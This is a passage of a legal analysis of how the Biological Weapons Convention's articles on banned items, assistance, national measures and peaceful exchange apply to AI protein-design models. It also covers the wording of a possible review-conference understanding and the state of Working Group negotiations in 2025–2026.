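Article I can apply to a technology without banning it, as it does to genetic engineering. Applied to a protein model, the sentence forbids hostile use of the model but does not ban the model itself. It is easy to misread as a ban on the technology because it uses "developments" to mean advances in science, whereas Article I uses "develop" for what a state may not do with agents and weapons.

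Alexanian and colleagues cite the International Court of Justice's 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons to support their view that international law applies to new technologies. In that opinion, the Court applied the law on the use of force to weapons of every kind. This again supports the view that Article I covers an agent designed with AI, because the way a weapon was designed does not change whether it is a weapon. But the opinion does not make the design tool itself a weapon.

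Even after the sentence, the parties have not said when work on a computer becomes development, whether "equipment" can include software, or whether it matters that a model was trained for a hostile purpose if nobody goes on to design an agent with it.

### The debate over the definition

Some writers think the Convention's definition needs no change. *¿Cuál será el impacto de la IA en el tratado sobre armas*, an analysis on the website of Argentina's National Defence University (UNDEF), states, "An AI-augmented biological weapon is still a biological weapon". Bijl and colleagues also defend this view. They argue that AI-designed pathogens, automated laboratories and language models that make weapons easier to build all lead to the use of biological agents, which the definition already covers when the purpose is hostile. They regard a new definition as a distraction from the Convention's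 real weakness, the difficulty of proving what a state intended.

This argument is sound for biological agents but less complete for tools, because a language model that helps someone grow a pathogen does not become a biological agent when that person succeeds. Defenders of the definition could reply that if Article I applies to the state that develops the weapon, it need not cover the software as well, just as it does not list microscopes.

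The usual name for this approach, an "intent-based" definition, is also slightly imprecise. Under the English text, an agent's type and quantity must have a *justification*, which an outsider can partly judge from the amounts and the facilities. The French text requires them to be "destinés" to peaceful ends, which is closer to intention. On the English wording, a state that held a dangerous designed virus and could give no peaceful reason for it would be in breach even if nobody could prove what it planned.

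Bijl and colleagues propose to make the definition usable by rating biological facilities on four indicators: technical risk, executive oversight, negligence and transparency. The lowest of four tiers would contain well-run, open laboratories, and the highest would contain those where strong circumstantial evidence pointed to deliberate misuse or dangerous negligence. A place in the highest tier could justify a formal investigation. They accept that rating carelessness and hostility on the same scale risks blurring the two.

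The scheme is also hard to apply to AI design work, because it assesses research and production facilities, and a team that only designs sequences may have no laboratory to visit. Inspectors could look at the team's computers, but indicators such as containment, biosafety training and stored samples would be of little use. The scheme could begin to work once the team, or a partner, started to make what the team had designed.

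In *Redefining Biological Weapons*, a paper for a biosecurity competition sponsored by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, Borkar, Kumar and Connors (2025) want the parties to widen the definition because they worry about attacks carried out through computers. An attacker might break into a DNA synthesis company's systems and change an order for a harmless protein so that the machine makes the gene for a toxin. The paper also cites the 2017 NotPetya malware, which halted vaccine production at the drug company Merck for months. The attackers in that case made no biological agent, and any harm to health came from the missing medicine.

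The proposed solution is for a review conference, or a special meeting of the Convention's working groups, to affirm a longer version of Article I. Its equipment clause would cover "weapons, equipment, digital systems, computer code, or other means of delivery" designed, for hostile purposes, to activate or enable the production or use of agents, or to disrupt the production of a critical biological commodity. The current clause covers only items designed to use agents.

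The synthesis attack does not require this change. Borkar and colleagues accept that the end product is a biological weapon, and describe the cyberattack as a new "method of production", a phrase already in Article I. Their case is stronger for software that enables production, because the present clause does not cover it. Their wording would ban a model that an army trained to design plague strains for war, but not a company's general protein model, because its makers had no hostile purpose.

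However, much of the new wording would be hard to defend as interpretation. An interpreter might accept that "equipment" now includes computer code. But replacing "use" with "production or use" would add "production", a word the drafters used in Article IX and left out of Article I. A ban on disrupting vaccine supplies would go further, since it would apply to attacks that involve no biological agent, and Article I describes no such attacks. Under the tests for amendment, both changes would probably need the Article XI procedure.

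Borkar and colleagues also want "biological agent" to include microbes that damage steel, concrete or electronics. They fear that the Convention's focus on people, animals and plants leaves such microbes out. The text of Article I does not say what an agent must harm, so a bacterium engineered to corrode an enemy's pipelines could already qualify. The 1991 understanding on plants and animals makes this slightly less certain, because a state could claim that the parties meant their list of living targets to be complete. An AI design tool could help create such a microbe, but the uncertainty is about the target and would exist without AI.

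Both camps agree that Article I covers a weapon that someone designed with AI. They disagree about whether the parties should also be able to act against software built for hostile purposes before anyone uses it to produce a biological agent. Bijl and colleagues would look for suspicious conduct at facilities, whereas Borkar and colleagues would make the software itself unlawful. Only the second approach needs new law, and its benefit depends on how often a state would build such software without going on to produce an agent.

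### Three hypothetical cases

The table shows the results of applying the four claims to three cases, assuming that the government or company holds the model in a country that is party to the Convention.

| Case | The agent | The design work | The tool | Possessing the tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A state weapons programme uses a design model | Banned once it exists | Development, probably even before synthesis | Not a banned item | No breach by itself |
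| A company offers a general-purpose protein model | None without a peaceful purpose | Lawful | Not a banned item | No breach |
| A state trains a model to design weapons but never uses it | None exists | Disputed | Probably not a banned item | Probably no breach |

If an army buys access to a commercial protein model, uses it to redesign a toxin so that existing antidotes no longer work, and then makes and tests the best candidates, it breaches Article I by developing and producing toxins without a peaceful justification. The breach would be the same if the army had used a general language model or designed the toxin by hand. The commercial model remains lawful.

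If the army stops with a ranked list of designs, the case is closer, but the better reading is that this is still development, because of the military specification and the choice of candidates. The army might answer that it wanted to know which toxins an enemy could build so that it could prepare new antidotes. That is a protective purpose, and a defence laboratory may need such designs. But the argument should fail if nobody in the programme was working on antidotes. According to the American list of parties, India stated when it signed the Convention that the peaceful exemption would not "create a loophole" for producing or keeping weapons. A party that accepted a claim of defence without evidence would create such a loophole.

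A company trains a model on public protein data and sells access to firms that design medicines and industrial enzymes. The model could also propose toxins. The Convention places its duties on states, so the company cannot breach Article I. A government that bought the same model for its public laboratories would not breach it either, because the training has a peaceful purpose, the product has many uses, and no one is developing a weapon.

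The result does not depend on how much harm others could do with the model. Article I lets a government keep a laboratory strain of anthrax for vaccine work, in quantities that the work justifies, even though a terrorist could misuse it. It would be odd to treat software more strictly than the bacterium. If a customer used the model to design a weapon, the home state's duties would come mainly from Article IV.

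**The unused model.** A defence ministry gathers data on how viruses spread and evade immunity, and trains a model whose only stated purpose is to design biological weapons. A new government cancels the project before anyone uses the model to design anything. The files remain on a server.

The argument for a breach is that the ministry had started to develop weapons. It had a hostile purpose, a budget and a plan, and the model was a step towards an agent. If "develop" covers design work, it should probably also cover building a tool solely for that work. The preamble's aim of excluding any possibility of biological weapons supports this reading.

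But the ministry had not chosen any agent, so there was no particular type or quantity to judge. Its work closely fits the phrase "research aimed at production", which was in the British drafts but is not in Article I. A state could fairly say that it had prepared to develop weapons and then decided against it. Neither reading is clearly right, and governments that wanted to treat the training as a breach could not rely on the 2006 sentence to settle the question.

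The model files left on the server are a harder case. Article II required each party to destroy its banned items or divert them to peaceful purposes within nine months of the Convention's entry into force, and Article I forbids it to retain them now. If the model is not a banned item, neither article requires the new government to delete it. If that government kept the model, a later one could immediately start using it to develop weapons.

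## Duties not to assist and to legislate nationally

Companies and universities build most AI design tools, and Article I hardly applies to these tools because it binds only states and a design model is probably not an item it bans. Articles III and IV may matter more. Article III forbids a government from helping another state obtain biological weapons, and Article IV requires it to stop people under its authority from making them. A tool can be relevant to either duty without being a weapon, since a government can help a weapons programme by supplying lawful goods, and may have to regulate lawful goods to prevent one.

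### What Article III forbids

Article III's ban on transfers covers only the items listed in Article I, so it probably leaves out design models. Its ban on assistance covers any form of help, including money, training or software, because each party undertakes "not in any way to assist, encourage, or induce" others to make or acquire the banned items.

Article III's ban on assistance covers only help given to states, groups of states and international organisations. This includes states outside the Convention but not terrorist groups or private persons. Security Council Resolution 1540 largely fills that gap by requiring every state to refrain from supporting non-state actors that try to develop or acquire biological weapons.

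To breach Article III's ban on assistance, the help must also be help "to manufacture or otherwise acquire" a banned item. Article I forbids states to "develop" such items as well, but Article III does not use that word. If one government lent another a design model and the recipient produced only a list of sequences, the lender could argue that it had assisted development, not manufacture. This defence would be weak if the recipient planned to make the agents, because designing an agent is ordinarily a step towards making it.

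Finally, the assistance must come from the state itself. Under the general law of state responsibility, a state is not responsible for a private company's conduct unless, for example, the company acts on the state's instructions or under its direction or control. A government would therefore assist mainly through its own acts, such as publishing a model from a national laboratory, funding a foreign project or granting an export licence.

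### Whether reckless help is enough

Article III does not state what a government must know about the recipient's plans. Sims pointed out that no word such as "knowingly" or "intentionally" qualifies the duty, and concluded that it covers "unwitting or unintended assistance as well as deliberate assistance". He added that a state could breach it through recklessness, which ordinarily means taking a known, serious risk without good reason.

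Unwitting help and reckless help are different standards. If a government licenses the sale of a fermenter to a foreign vaccine plant after proper checks, and the plant later secretly turns to making weapons, the government has helped unwittingly but not recklessly. If that were a breach, almost any trade in biological equipment could put a government in breach, and few could risk the peaceful exchanges that Article X requires them to facilitate. Sims has a much stronger case that reckless help is a breach.

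The general law on helping another state break international law is stricter about proof. Under Article 16 of the International Law Commission's 2001 articles on state responsibility, a state is responsible for aiding another state's wrongful act if it does so "with knowledge of the circumstances" and the act would also be wrongful if the aiding state committed it. Moynihan (2016), in the Chatham House paper *Aiding and Assisting*, notes that the Commission's commentary appears to go further than the article by requiring that the state give the aid "with a view to" facilitating the wrongful act.

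Recklessness does not meet either version of this test. Most writers Moynihan surveys think the assisting state must know of the specific illegality, though they accept near-certainty in place of actual knowledge. During the drafting, the Netherlands proposed a lower threshold, under which a state would be responsible if it "should have known" the circumstances, but the Commission did not adopt it. *Guiding Principles on Shared Responsibility in International Law* (2023) would accept the Dutch wording, but these principles are a proposal and do not show that states have changed the rule.

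The International Court of Justice considered a similar question in its 2007 judgment on Bosnia's claim that Serbia was complicit in the genocide at Srebrenica. Serbia had supplied the Bosnian Serb forces, but the Court rejected the claim because it found no proof that Serbia knew of their intent to commit genocide when it supplied them. Although the Court was applying the Genocide Convention, it drew on Article 16 of the Articles on State Responsibility, which it regarded as customary law.

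But treaties can contain their own rules on assistance, so Article 16 does not settle what BWC Article III means. Moynihan finds that such rules typically demand more of assisting states than Article 16 does. Article III clearly goes further in one way, since it forbids helping even a state that never joined the Convention, whereas Article 16 applies only if the recipient is breaking its own obligations.

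The wording gives Sims some support, since Article III does not expressly require knowledge. Drafters can include such a requirement when they want one. The 2013 Arms Trade Treaty, for example, bans certain arms transfers if a state "has knowledge at the time of authorization" that the recipient would use the arms for atrocities. But Article III lists "assist" alongside "encourage" and "induce", which are hard to do by accident, so "assist" may also imply knowledge.

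The parties' statements slightly favour Sims's view. The BWC Seventh Review Conference's *Proposals made to the Committee of the Whole* (2011) reprints the 2006 declaration, in which the parties called for controls to ensure that states authorise transfers "only when the intended use is for purposes not prohibited under the Convention". To apply that standard, an official has to ask what the buyer intends. A government that has to ask would find it hard to plead ignorance if it ignored an obvious warning. Article III is therefore better read as covering reckless help but not innocent mistakes.

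No declaration states this, however. Sims wanted the Fifth Review Conference to identify activities so irresponsible that they amount to reckless assistance, as the parties had declared some open-air experiments inconsistent with Article I. The conference did not, and the declarations of 2006 and 2011 do not address what a state must know.

### Releasing model weights and selling access

A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training. Anyone who has them can run the model, retrain it and remove its safeguards, and the developer cannot take them back. A developer can instead keep the weights on its own servers and sell access over the internet, which allows it to check customers, read their requests and close accounts.

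If a national laboratory publishes the weights of a general protein model, the government probably does not breach Article III, even though it knows that weapons scientists somewhere could download them. Article 16 requires knowledge of a particular wrongful act, and a general awareness of possible misuse falls well short of that. Publication is also not reckless if the model has large peaceful benefits and adds little to what a weapons programme could already do.

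The answer might change if the laboratory had trained the model on data about how viruses infect people, found in its tests that the model could make a known pathogen more dangerous, and published it without considering who might use it. On Sims's reading, the government would be assisting any state that used the model to make a weapon. Under Article 16, the government would probably still not be responsible, because it had no particular state in mind.

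Article 16 also requires the help to contribute significantly to the wrongful act. Moynihan gives the example of a state that donates ten jeeps for traffic policing, which frees the recipient's other jeeps for attacks on a rebel group, and doubts that so remote a connection is enough. A general language model that handles a defence ministry's correspondence while its scientists build weapons has a similarly remote connection, but a design model that proposes the toxin they make is much more closely connected to the weapon.

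Selling access gives the developer more information, which can also reach its government. Suppose a foreign military institute buys access to a company's model, and the company warns its export authority that the institute is trying to design toxins that existing antidotes cannot treat. If the authority renews the licence without asking for an explanation, that looks like recklessness, and with stronger evidence it could amount to knowledge.

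Under a strict knowledge test, therefore, a government that never asks what a model can do, or who is using it, is harder to hold responsible than one that monitors carefully. A recklessness test reduces this advantage, because a government that already suspects a serious danger cannot avoid responsibility by refusing to look. It still does not cover a government that has no suspicion.

If a company releases model weights without government involvement, Article III probably does not apply. The government has only failed to stop the release, and Moynihan reports the traditional view that an omission is not aid under Article 16. The phrase "not in any way to assist" could cover deliberate inaction, but whether a government must control its companies depends mainly on Article IV.

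### "Any necessary measures"

Article IV requires states to "prohibit and prevent" biological weapons. To prohibit them, a state needs a law that forbids people to develop, produce, stockpile, acquire or retain them. This is a duty of result, so a state without such a law is in breach even if nobody on its territory has ever tried to make a weapon.

The duty to "prevent" is different, because no government can guarantee that every secret laboratory will fail. International courts usually read duties of prevention as duties of diligence, which require a serious effort but not success. In a 1988 case about opponents disrupting an anti-abortion demonstration in Austria, the European Court of Human Rights said that states must take "reasonable and appropriate measures" to enable lawful demonstrations to proceed peacefully, but cannot guarantee that they will.

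The Srebrenica judgment shows that a state can breach a duty to prevent with less knowledge than complicity requires. The Court cleared Serbia of complicity in genocide but held that it had breached its separate duty to prevent genocide. For that breach, it was enough that Serbia should normally have been aware of a serious danger and had not used the means reasonably available to it. By analogy, a government that did not know about a weapons project might escape Article III but breach Article IV because it should have noticed the project and acted.

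Sims called Article IV "a rigorous requirement", and the word "necessary" supports him. Article IV does not refer to measures that a state *considers* necessary, whereas the withdrawal clause in Article XIII depends on what a party itself "decides". Other parties may therefore dispute a state's judgment of which measures are necessary, although the reference to constitutional processes lets the state choose its methods.

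Japan's experience suggests that the parties do not treat Article IV as a guarantee that prevention will succeed. In the early 1990s the cult Aum Shinrikyo tried to make botulinum toxin and sprayed anthrax bacteria from a building in Tokyo, although Japan had already outlawed biological weapons. No party appears to have accused Japan of breaching Article IV, but this could reflect diplomatic sympathy rather than a shared view of the law.

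Article IV requires a government to prevent the making of biological weapons, and it does not limit the measures to banned items. Controlling a lawful AI tool may therefore be necessary. Whether it is depends on how much the tool would help a weapon maker, whether the same capability is freely available elsewhere, and whether another control would work as well. For instance, if DNA suppliers reliably refused dangerous orders, controls on AI models might add less. A country that hosts leading AI developers would also have to do more than a country that hosts none.

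Article IV applies only to places under a state's jurisdiction or control, and this limit could matter more than the meaning of "necessary". If a company in one country releases a model's weights and a terrorist group in another uses them, the group develops the weapon outside the company's country, so Article IV would probably apply to the country where the group works. Article III's ban on assistance would not apply because the group is not a state. If the group instead used the model through the company's servers, part of the design work would take place in the company's home country, which would make it easier to apply Article IV there.

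Resolution 1540 fills part of the remaining gap by requiring states to control exports of materials related to biological weapons. It defines these materials to include technology that could be used for a weapon's "design", but only if treaties, multilateral arrangements or national lists already cover that technology. The definition therefore does not automatically include every AI design tool.

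### The understandings on national measures

The parties have often described the measures they expect under Articles III and IV. The table draws on the 2006 and 2011 declarations, and its 1996 and 2016 entries come from Alexanian and colleagues.

| Subject | What the parties said | Does it reach information or software? |
|---|---|---|
| Terrorism and crime | National measures are needed to exclude the use of biological weapons (1996) | Not expressly |
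| Penal law | Parties should adopt laws, including criminal laws, against the activities in Article I (2006, 2011, 2016) | Only as far as Article I does |
| Export controls | Parties should have effective controls on direct and indirect transfers (2006, 2011, 2016) | Possibly, as "transfers relevant to the Convention" |
| Security of agents | Parties should protect agents and toxins in laboratories and during transport (2006, 2011) | No |
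| Training | Parties should promote education for people able to modify agents (2006, 2011) | It covers people with knowledge, but does not restrict what they share |
| Management standards | Voluntary biosafety and biosecurity standards have value (2011) | Not expressly |

None of these sentences mentions software, digital sequences or intangible transfers, such as sending a file by email. The security understanding is clearly about physical material, so a government that secured model weights as it does anthrax would be going beyond it.

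The export control understanding is the most promising for covering AI design tools. The parties did not limit "transfers" to physical goods. According to Smith and colleagues, national export controls already apply to software and technology as well as goods, and bind research institutes and universities as well as companies. VERTIC's list of cases includes a fine on Princeton University for exporting pathogens without a licence.

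In the same part of the 2006 declaration, the parties mentioned "scientific knowledge, technology, equipment and materials" only to say that states should not use Article III to restrict their transfer for peaceful purposes. A government opposed to AI controls could argue that the parties named knowledge only to protect it. Another government could reply that peaceful transfers of knowledge would not need protection from Article III if the article could never affect them.

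Like the call for export controls, most of these sentences are requests or recommendations, so they are weak evidence of what Article IV requires. The 2011 reference to management standards even describes them as voluntary. Such a sentence can still have practical effects, and Arms Control Law's *Increasing assurance under the BTWC through biorisk management standards* (2020) traces how this one was realized in December 2019. Official guidance is no more binding. UNODA, the United Nations disarmament office, states that nothing in its guide to national implementation is intended to confer additional obligations.

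### The American and British statutes

Whether an act is a crime depends heavily on the wording of domestic law, as the American and British laws against biological weapons show. An understanding that a treaty requires something does not by itself make it a crime to do otherwise.

Section 175 of title 18 of the United States Code punishes anyone who knowingly develops, produces, stockpiles, transfers, acquires, retains or possesses a biological agent, toxin or delivery system for use as a weapon, or who "knowingly assists a foreign state or any organization to do so". The maximum sentence is life in prison. Because "any organization" includes terrorist groups, the statute covers more recipients than Article III. Its knowledge requirement makes it narrower than Sims's reading, since a developer who recklessly released a model would not be knowingly assisting anyone.

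The American statute also covers attempts and conspiracies, so a prosecutor could charge people who used a model to plan a weapon without first proving that computer design is "development". But the model itself is not a banned item, because the statute has no general category for equipment and defines a delivery system as a vector or something specifically designed to deliver or disseminate an agent, toxin or vector.

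Britain's Biological Weapons Act 1974 follows the Convention more closely. Section 1 forbids anyone to develop, produce, stockpile, acquire or retain agents and toxins that have no peaceful justification, or any "weapon, equipment or means of delivery" designed to use them for hostile purposes. In 2001 Parliament added a ban on transferring an agent or toxin that is likely to be put to non-peaceful use, if the person transferring it "knows or has reason to believe" this. That standard of knowledge would fit a careless supplier of dangerous software, but the ban covers only agents and toxins.

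An understanding could influence how British judges read the 1974 Act. They presume that Parliament meant to comply with the country's treaties, and the Act uses several of the Convention's words. If the parties agreed that "develop" includes designing an agent on a computer, a court could adopt that meaning in an unclear case. The same argument could be made about "equipment", but judges are reluctant to expand a criminal offence in ways an accused person could not have foreseen. That reluctance could weigh against relying on a BWC declaration, since few software engineers read them.

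Parliament would have to create any new offence. In *R v Jones* (2006), the House of Lords held that aggression, though a crime under customary international law, was not a crime in English law without a statute making it one. An understanding that Article IV requires safety tests for AI models would therefore not make it a crime to skip the tests.

American courts would have less room to rely on an understanding. It might help them decide whether a purpose is "peaceful", but it could not remove the word "knowingly" from the statute or make design software count as a delivery system. Section 175 also exempts possession reasonably justified by "bona fide research", a phrase that does not appear in Article I. Even if the parties agreed on a stricter view of research, that exemption would remain in the statute until Congress changed it.

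American courts keep closely to the text, as a mistake in a neighbouring section shows. Prosecutors charged a man in Georgia with possessing ricin, a toxin that the BWC plainly covers, without registering it. The section referred to the wrong parts of a federal list and so omitted ricin. A judge dismissed the charge in 2018, and Congress had to correct the law. VERTIC's list includes articles on both the error and the correction. A court that would not add a well-known toxin to a criminal statute is unlikely to add AI models because of a conference declaration.

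Governments can sometimes act without a new statute. American and British ministries, for example, can add software and technology to their export control lists under existing laws. A review conference understanding could give them a reason to do so, and a company that then exported a listed model without a licence would break domestic law.

### The right to peaceful exchange

Article X limits these controls. Besides the duty not to hamper development, it gives each party a right to take part in "the fullest possible exchange" of materials, equipment and "scientific and technological information" for peaceful purposes, and requires each party to facilitate that exchange. In 2006 the parties called the duty to facilitate exchange "a legal obligation", firmer language than they used for export controls.

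AI design tools fit Article X more easily than Article I. A model that helps researchers design vaccines can readily be described as technological information, but it is difficult to call it an agent or a piece of weapons equipment. A state that lost access to such models could therefore rely on the Convention's express words, while the state that restricted them would have to argue that its restrictions were "necessary" under Article IV.

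The right in Article X belongs to states and protects only peaceful uses. The phrase "fullest possible" does not entitle a government to a particular company's model weights. Alexanian and colleagues conclude from Article X that controls on synthetic DNA should reasonably distinguish between peaceful and prohibited uses. The same test would suit AI, but it may be harder to apply, since a scientist designing an antidote and one designing a weapon could both ask a model how a toxin binds to human cells.

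Checking the customers of a hosted model would usually be compatible with Article X, as would licensing based on the buyer and intended use. A ban on supplying biological models to any developing country would be very hard to defend. Restrictions on releasing weights fall between these cases, because open models can be the only ones that a poorly funded laboratory can afford to run and adapt. A government could more easily justify withholding the few models it had found dangerous in testing than withholding biological models in general.

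Governments have argued about this balance for decades. During the protocol negotiations of 1995 to 2001, some regarded export controls as discriminatory, particularly those coordinated by the Australia Group. The argument continued in 2026 in the working group on strengthening the Convention. CBW Events reports that delegations provisionally agreed on a paragraph about "restrictions and/or limitations" on transfers after its drafters rewrote it to recall understandings from earlier review conferences. The delegations accepted only one of its two sub-paragraphs.

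## How an understanding on AI would have to be worded and adopted

A review conference could deal with AI in one sentence, but the legal effect would depend on which sentence the parties chose. The four below are the author's own illustrations, not proposals from any government:

- **Scope:** Article I applies to developments in artificial intelligence.
- **Development:** To "develop" an agent or toxin under Article I includes using an AI tool to design one that has no peaceful justification.
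- **Equipment:** "Equipment" in Article I includes AI models capable of designing biological weapons.
- **Testing:** Article IV requires each party to make developers test and safeguard their AI design tools.

The ratings for consensus in the table are rough judgments, based on what delegations have said about related subjects.

| Sentence | Does it interpret the Convention? | How specific is it? | Can the text bear it? | What would it add to present law? | Chance of consensus |
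|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Yes | Low | Yes | Very little | Good |
| Development | Yes | High | Yes, on the better reading | It would settle a real doubt | Moderate |
| Equipment | In form only | Medium | Probably not | A new kind of banned item | Poor |
| Testing | Partly | Medium | Only in a weaker form | A new duty for most governments | Very poor |

### What each sentence would achieve

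The scope sentence would be the easiest to adopt and would change the least. It would say that a named article applies to AI, which is an interpretation of the Convention that nothing in the text rules out. But the parties' 2006 sentence on scientific developments already covers AI, and naming AI would not settle when work on a computer breaches the Convention or what governments must do about AI tools.

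A drawback of naming AI alone is that a state might later argue that some unnamed technology fell outside Article I. CBW Events' *The Sixth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2025) reports that in August 2025 some delegations asked for "technology-agnostic" wording in another text because new areas of concern would emerge. The parties dropped their own list of scientific fields in 2006. They could avoid that argument by repeating the 2006 sentence and adding "including artificial intelligence".

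The development sentence would be more useful because it specifies what conduct the verb "develop" in Article I covers. The negotiators left research out of the Convention. Under this sentence, a state could no longer argue that designing a weapon on a computer is only research. The sentence also keeps the Convention's test of peaceful justification, so it would not affect a company that designs medicines.

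The understanding would be better worded as "by any means, including AI" than as a reference to AI tools alone, because a weapons designer might use ordinary software. Governments with defensive programmes would probably want it to mention protective purposes, since their scientists may study possible weapons to prepare treatments. Some delegations might also fear accusations based only on computer files. However, most of the wording comes from the Convention, which makes it harder to oppose. In August 2026 delegates settled much of a dispute over verification with a compromise that borrowed from Article I (CBW Events, *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group*, 2026).

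The equipment sentence looks like a definition, but the Convention covers equipment "designed to use" agents, and a design model is not designed to do that. The sentence would also extend the Convention's bans on transfer and possession to any model "capable of" designing a weapon, so governments would have to suppress many ordinary protein models. Limiting it to models built for weapons work would solve that problem but not the one about "use". The parties could more safely say that "equipment" includes software made to control the release of an agent.

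The sentence on testing would place the heaviest burden on governments. Article IV requires "any necessary measures" and leaves each government to choose them, so a state could reasonably argue that compulsory testing was a new rule. The parties would also have to agree on what developers should test for and what counts as a safeguard, or the sentence would be too vague to apply. A weaker version would require governments only to consider the risks from AI design tools when they decide which measures are necessary under Article IV. It would be easier to defend because it would explain an existing duty without prescribing one method for every country.

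The development sentence therefore best balances legal effect and the chance of agreement. Its supporters could also propose the weaker sentence on Article IV, but they should put it in a separate paragraph so that an objection to one need not block the other.

### What the Working Group's draft contains

An understanding on AI would most likely reach the next review conference through the working group that the parties set up in 2022 to strengthen the Convention. The group's mandate lists seven subjects, including scientific developments, verification and national implementation. Its *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025), which the chair submitted on 1 October 2025, refers to "emerging and converging technologies" but does not mention AI or interpret Article I.

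Most of its paragraphs on those technologies are recommendations, which a government could ignore without breaking any rule. They encourage parties to maintain "continuous vigilance", share their views in working papers and voluntarily use methods for forecasting misuse. A paragraph on national implementation likewise says that parties "should be encouraged" to update their laws on overseeing dual-use materials, technologies and science.

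Paragraph 13 comes closest to an interpretation. It says that parties should take national circumstances into account while developing "necessary measures at the national level to prohibit and prevent" the intentional misuse of biology arising from these technologies. The phrase closely follows Article IV and seems to be based on the assumption that the article's duty extends to new technologies. But the paragraph does not mention the article, and its main instruction is only about what governments should consider. If the parties wanted a clear legal statement, they could begin the paragraph with "Article IV requires".

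The draft would also create a scientific advisory body with two main parts. Every party could nominate an expert to a review group, and a smaller committee of up to 25 experts would report findings and recommendations. Temporary groups of up to 15 people could study a single subject, which could be AI. Under the draft, the body is "not intended to possess decision-making authority", so its experts could tell governments what a model can do, but the parties would have to decide how Article I applies.

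The body would prepare a broad study of science and technology for each review conference. The parties have not yet created the body, so the 2027 conference will probably have no such study, and the next conference would not meet until 2032. A government that wants an understanding on AI in 2027 will therefore need to supply the technical evidence itself or rely on experts outside the Convention.

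### The meetings of 2025 and 2026

The chair, Ambassador Frederico Meyer of Brazil, hoped to finish the report in December 2025. Delegates went through a shortened draft paragraph by paragraph and had reached page 21 of 29 when time ran out. They had agreed on about half of the text, so the group adopted only a procedural report and continued into 2026.

The annual Meeting of States Parties, which followed on 15 December, closed after one of its three available days. Russia repeated objections about how observers could take part, and the meeting could not adopt its rules of procedure. Delegations submitted written statements in place of the general debate. The BWC Meeting of States Parties' *Draft report of the 2025 Meeting of States Parties* (2025) lists 44 working papers by country, without titles or summaries. If a government stated its reading of Article I in one of them, others could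 easily have missed it, so their silence would be poor evidence that they agreed.

Progress was faster in 2026. Delegates had agreed on about 75 percent of the text, formally or informally, by the end of the February session, and on 93.5 percent by the end of August. All of this agreement is provisional because, under usual diplomatic practice, delegations may abandon their positions on individual paragraphs if they cannot agree on the whole document. The agreed paragraphs are therefore not yet subsequent agreements, even if some of them interpret the Convention.

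Meyer opened the August session by citing recent reports of scientists using AI to design viruses not previously seen in nature. He said that a gap might emerge between such capabilities and governments' ability to prevent misuse, and that closing it was "precisely why our work here matters". He did not propose an interpretation of any article.

The tenth session, the last under the group's mandate, opened in Geneva on 7 December 2026. In a video message, UN Secretary-General António Guterres warned that AI and advances in biotechnology were making the means to develop biological weapons easier to obtain. According to The Brussels Times' *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (2026), he also noted that the Convention has no permanent body to assess science and no way to verify compliance. Neither gap concerns the meaning of Article I, and an understanding on AI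 would not fill either one.

UNODA lists the session as running until 11 December, which gave delegates five days to settle the remaining disputes. These included how far the new bodies should work by consensus, what powers the annual meeting should have, and how to deal with sanctions and limits on trade. The annual meeting of 14–16 December is due to choose dates for the Tenth Review Conference in 2027. In the October 2025 draft, the chair proposed a three-week conference after a one-week preparatory committee.

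Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 conference, warned in August that without an agreement "the whole process risks imploding". Failure to agree would not prevent the next review conference from adopting an interpretation of Article I, but governments would have less time for it if they also had to rebuild the programme of work.

### Who might support or oppose an understanding

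CBW Events' reports on the sessions from August 2025 to August 2026 describe no proposal to interpret the Convention as covering AI, and no state that opposed the idea. The clearest calls for action have come from people who do not speak for a government: Meyer as chair, Guterres, and researchers. *Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention to address the biothreat spectrum* (Khotcholava, 2026), for example, argues that measures to strengthen the Convention must cover AI-enabled risks. States' positions on related questions suggest what they might say about an understanding.

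Russia is likely to examine any duty closely. In December 2025 it asked for the report to distinguish clearly between obligations and voluntary measures, because the text was meant to become part of a conference decision. Western European delegations thought the word "encouraged" already made the distinction. Russia's request would be a serious obstacle to the testing sentence, but it could help an interpretation of "develop", because the parties would have to say whether they were describing an existing obligation.

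Iran told the same session that new biological developments with a significant chemical aspect belong under the Chemical Weapons Convention. Guthrie replied that if chemical weapons negotiators reasoned the same way, such developments could fall outside both treaties. Many AI tools design proteins and small molecules as well as genetic sequences, so Iran might object to an understanding that covered all of these tools. The understanding could meet Iran's concern by referring only to "agents and toxins", the Biological Weapons Convention's own terms, and stating that it does not affect the Chemical Weapons Convention.

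The United States has been interested in AI mainly as a way to check compliance. On 15 December 2025, Under Secretary of State Thomas DiNanno attended a US event on President Trump's proposal for an AI verification system. CBW Events' *The Eighth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) reports that in February the Americans wanted future work on verification to focus on Articles I and II. That focus is compatible with an understanding on what "develop" means, but it suggests less interest in verifying duties under Article IV. American positions can also change quickly. In 2022 the United States supported endorsing the Tianjin guidelines, a voluntary code of conduct for scientists, but in August 2026 it proposed deleting the sentence that mentioned them.

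**China** promotes those guidelines and also wants a legally binding protocol with verification. It might accept an understanding on AI as a step towards one, or object that the parties were using it as a substitute for one. **India** has asked for any verification arrangements to apply equally and without discrimination. It might raise the same concern about an AI rule that exporting countries could use to deny models to others.

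None of these positions rules out the development sentence. The larger risk is that a government blocks it for reasons unrelated to AI, as seems to have happened to the whole declaration in 2022.

### Wording and recording the agreement

The parties should state the interpretation directly. "The Conference agrees that 'develop' in Article I shall be understood to include" leaves little doubt about what they are doing, unlike "The Conference recognises the importance of AI". In December 2025 delegates spent much of a day discussing whether various sentences should use words such as "may", "should" or "must". Those words suit recommendations and duties, but an interpretation needs a verb that states what the article means.

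The parties should also compare the translations before they adopt an understanding. In 2011 and 2016 the review conferences encouraged parties to report on peaceful cooperation "at least biannually", which in English can mean twice a year or every two years. Delegates noticed the ambiguity in August 2026. They found that the text in the other five official languages meant every two years, and a 2018 document from the Support Unit showed that governments had reported on that basis. The ambiguity was harmless because everyone agreed on what the conferences had meant. A similar ambiguity in a sentence about AI could be more serious, particularly in the words "develop" and "developments".

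The parties could put the interpretation in the decisions part of the final document as well as in the declaration. In 2022 they adopted decisions but no declaration, so an interpretation placed among the decisions might have survived. They could model the text on the Working Group's draft decision on peaceful cooperation, which first quotes what earlier conferences said about export controls and technology transfer and then sets out what the parties decide. A decision on AI could quote the 2006 sentence on science and then explain what it means for computer design. It would have to name Article I and use interpretive language, because most decisions concern meetings, money and staff.

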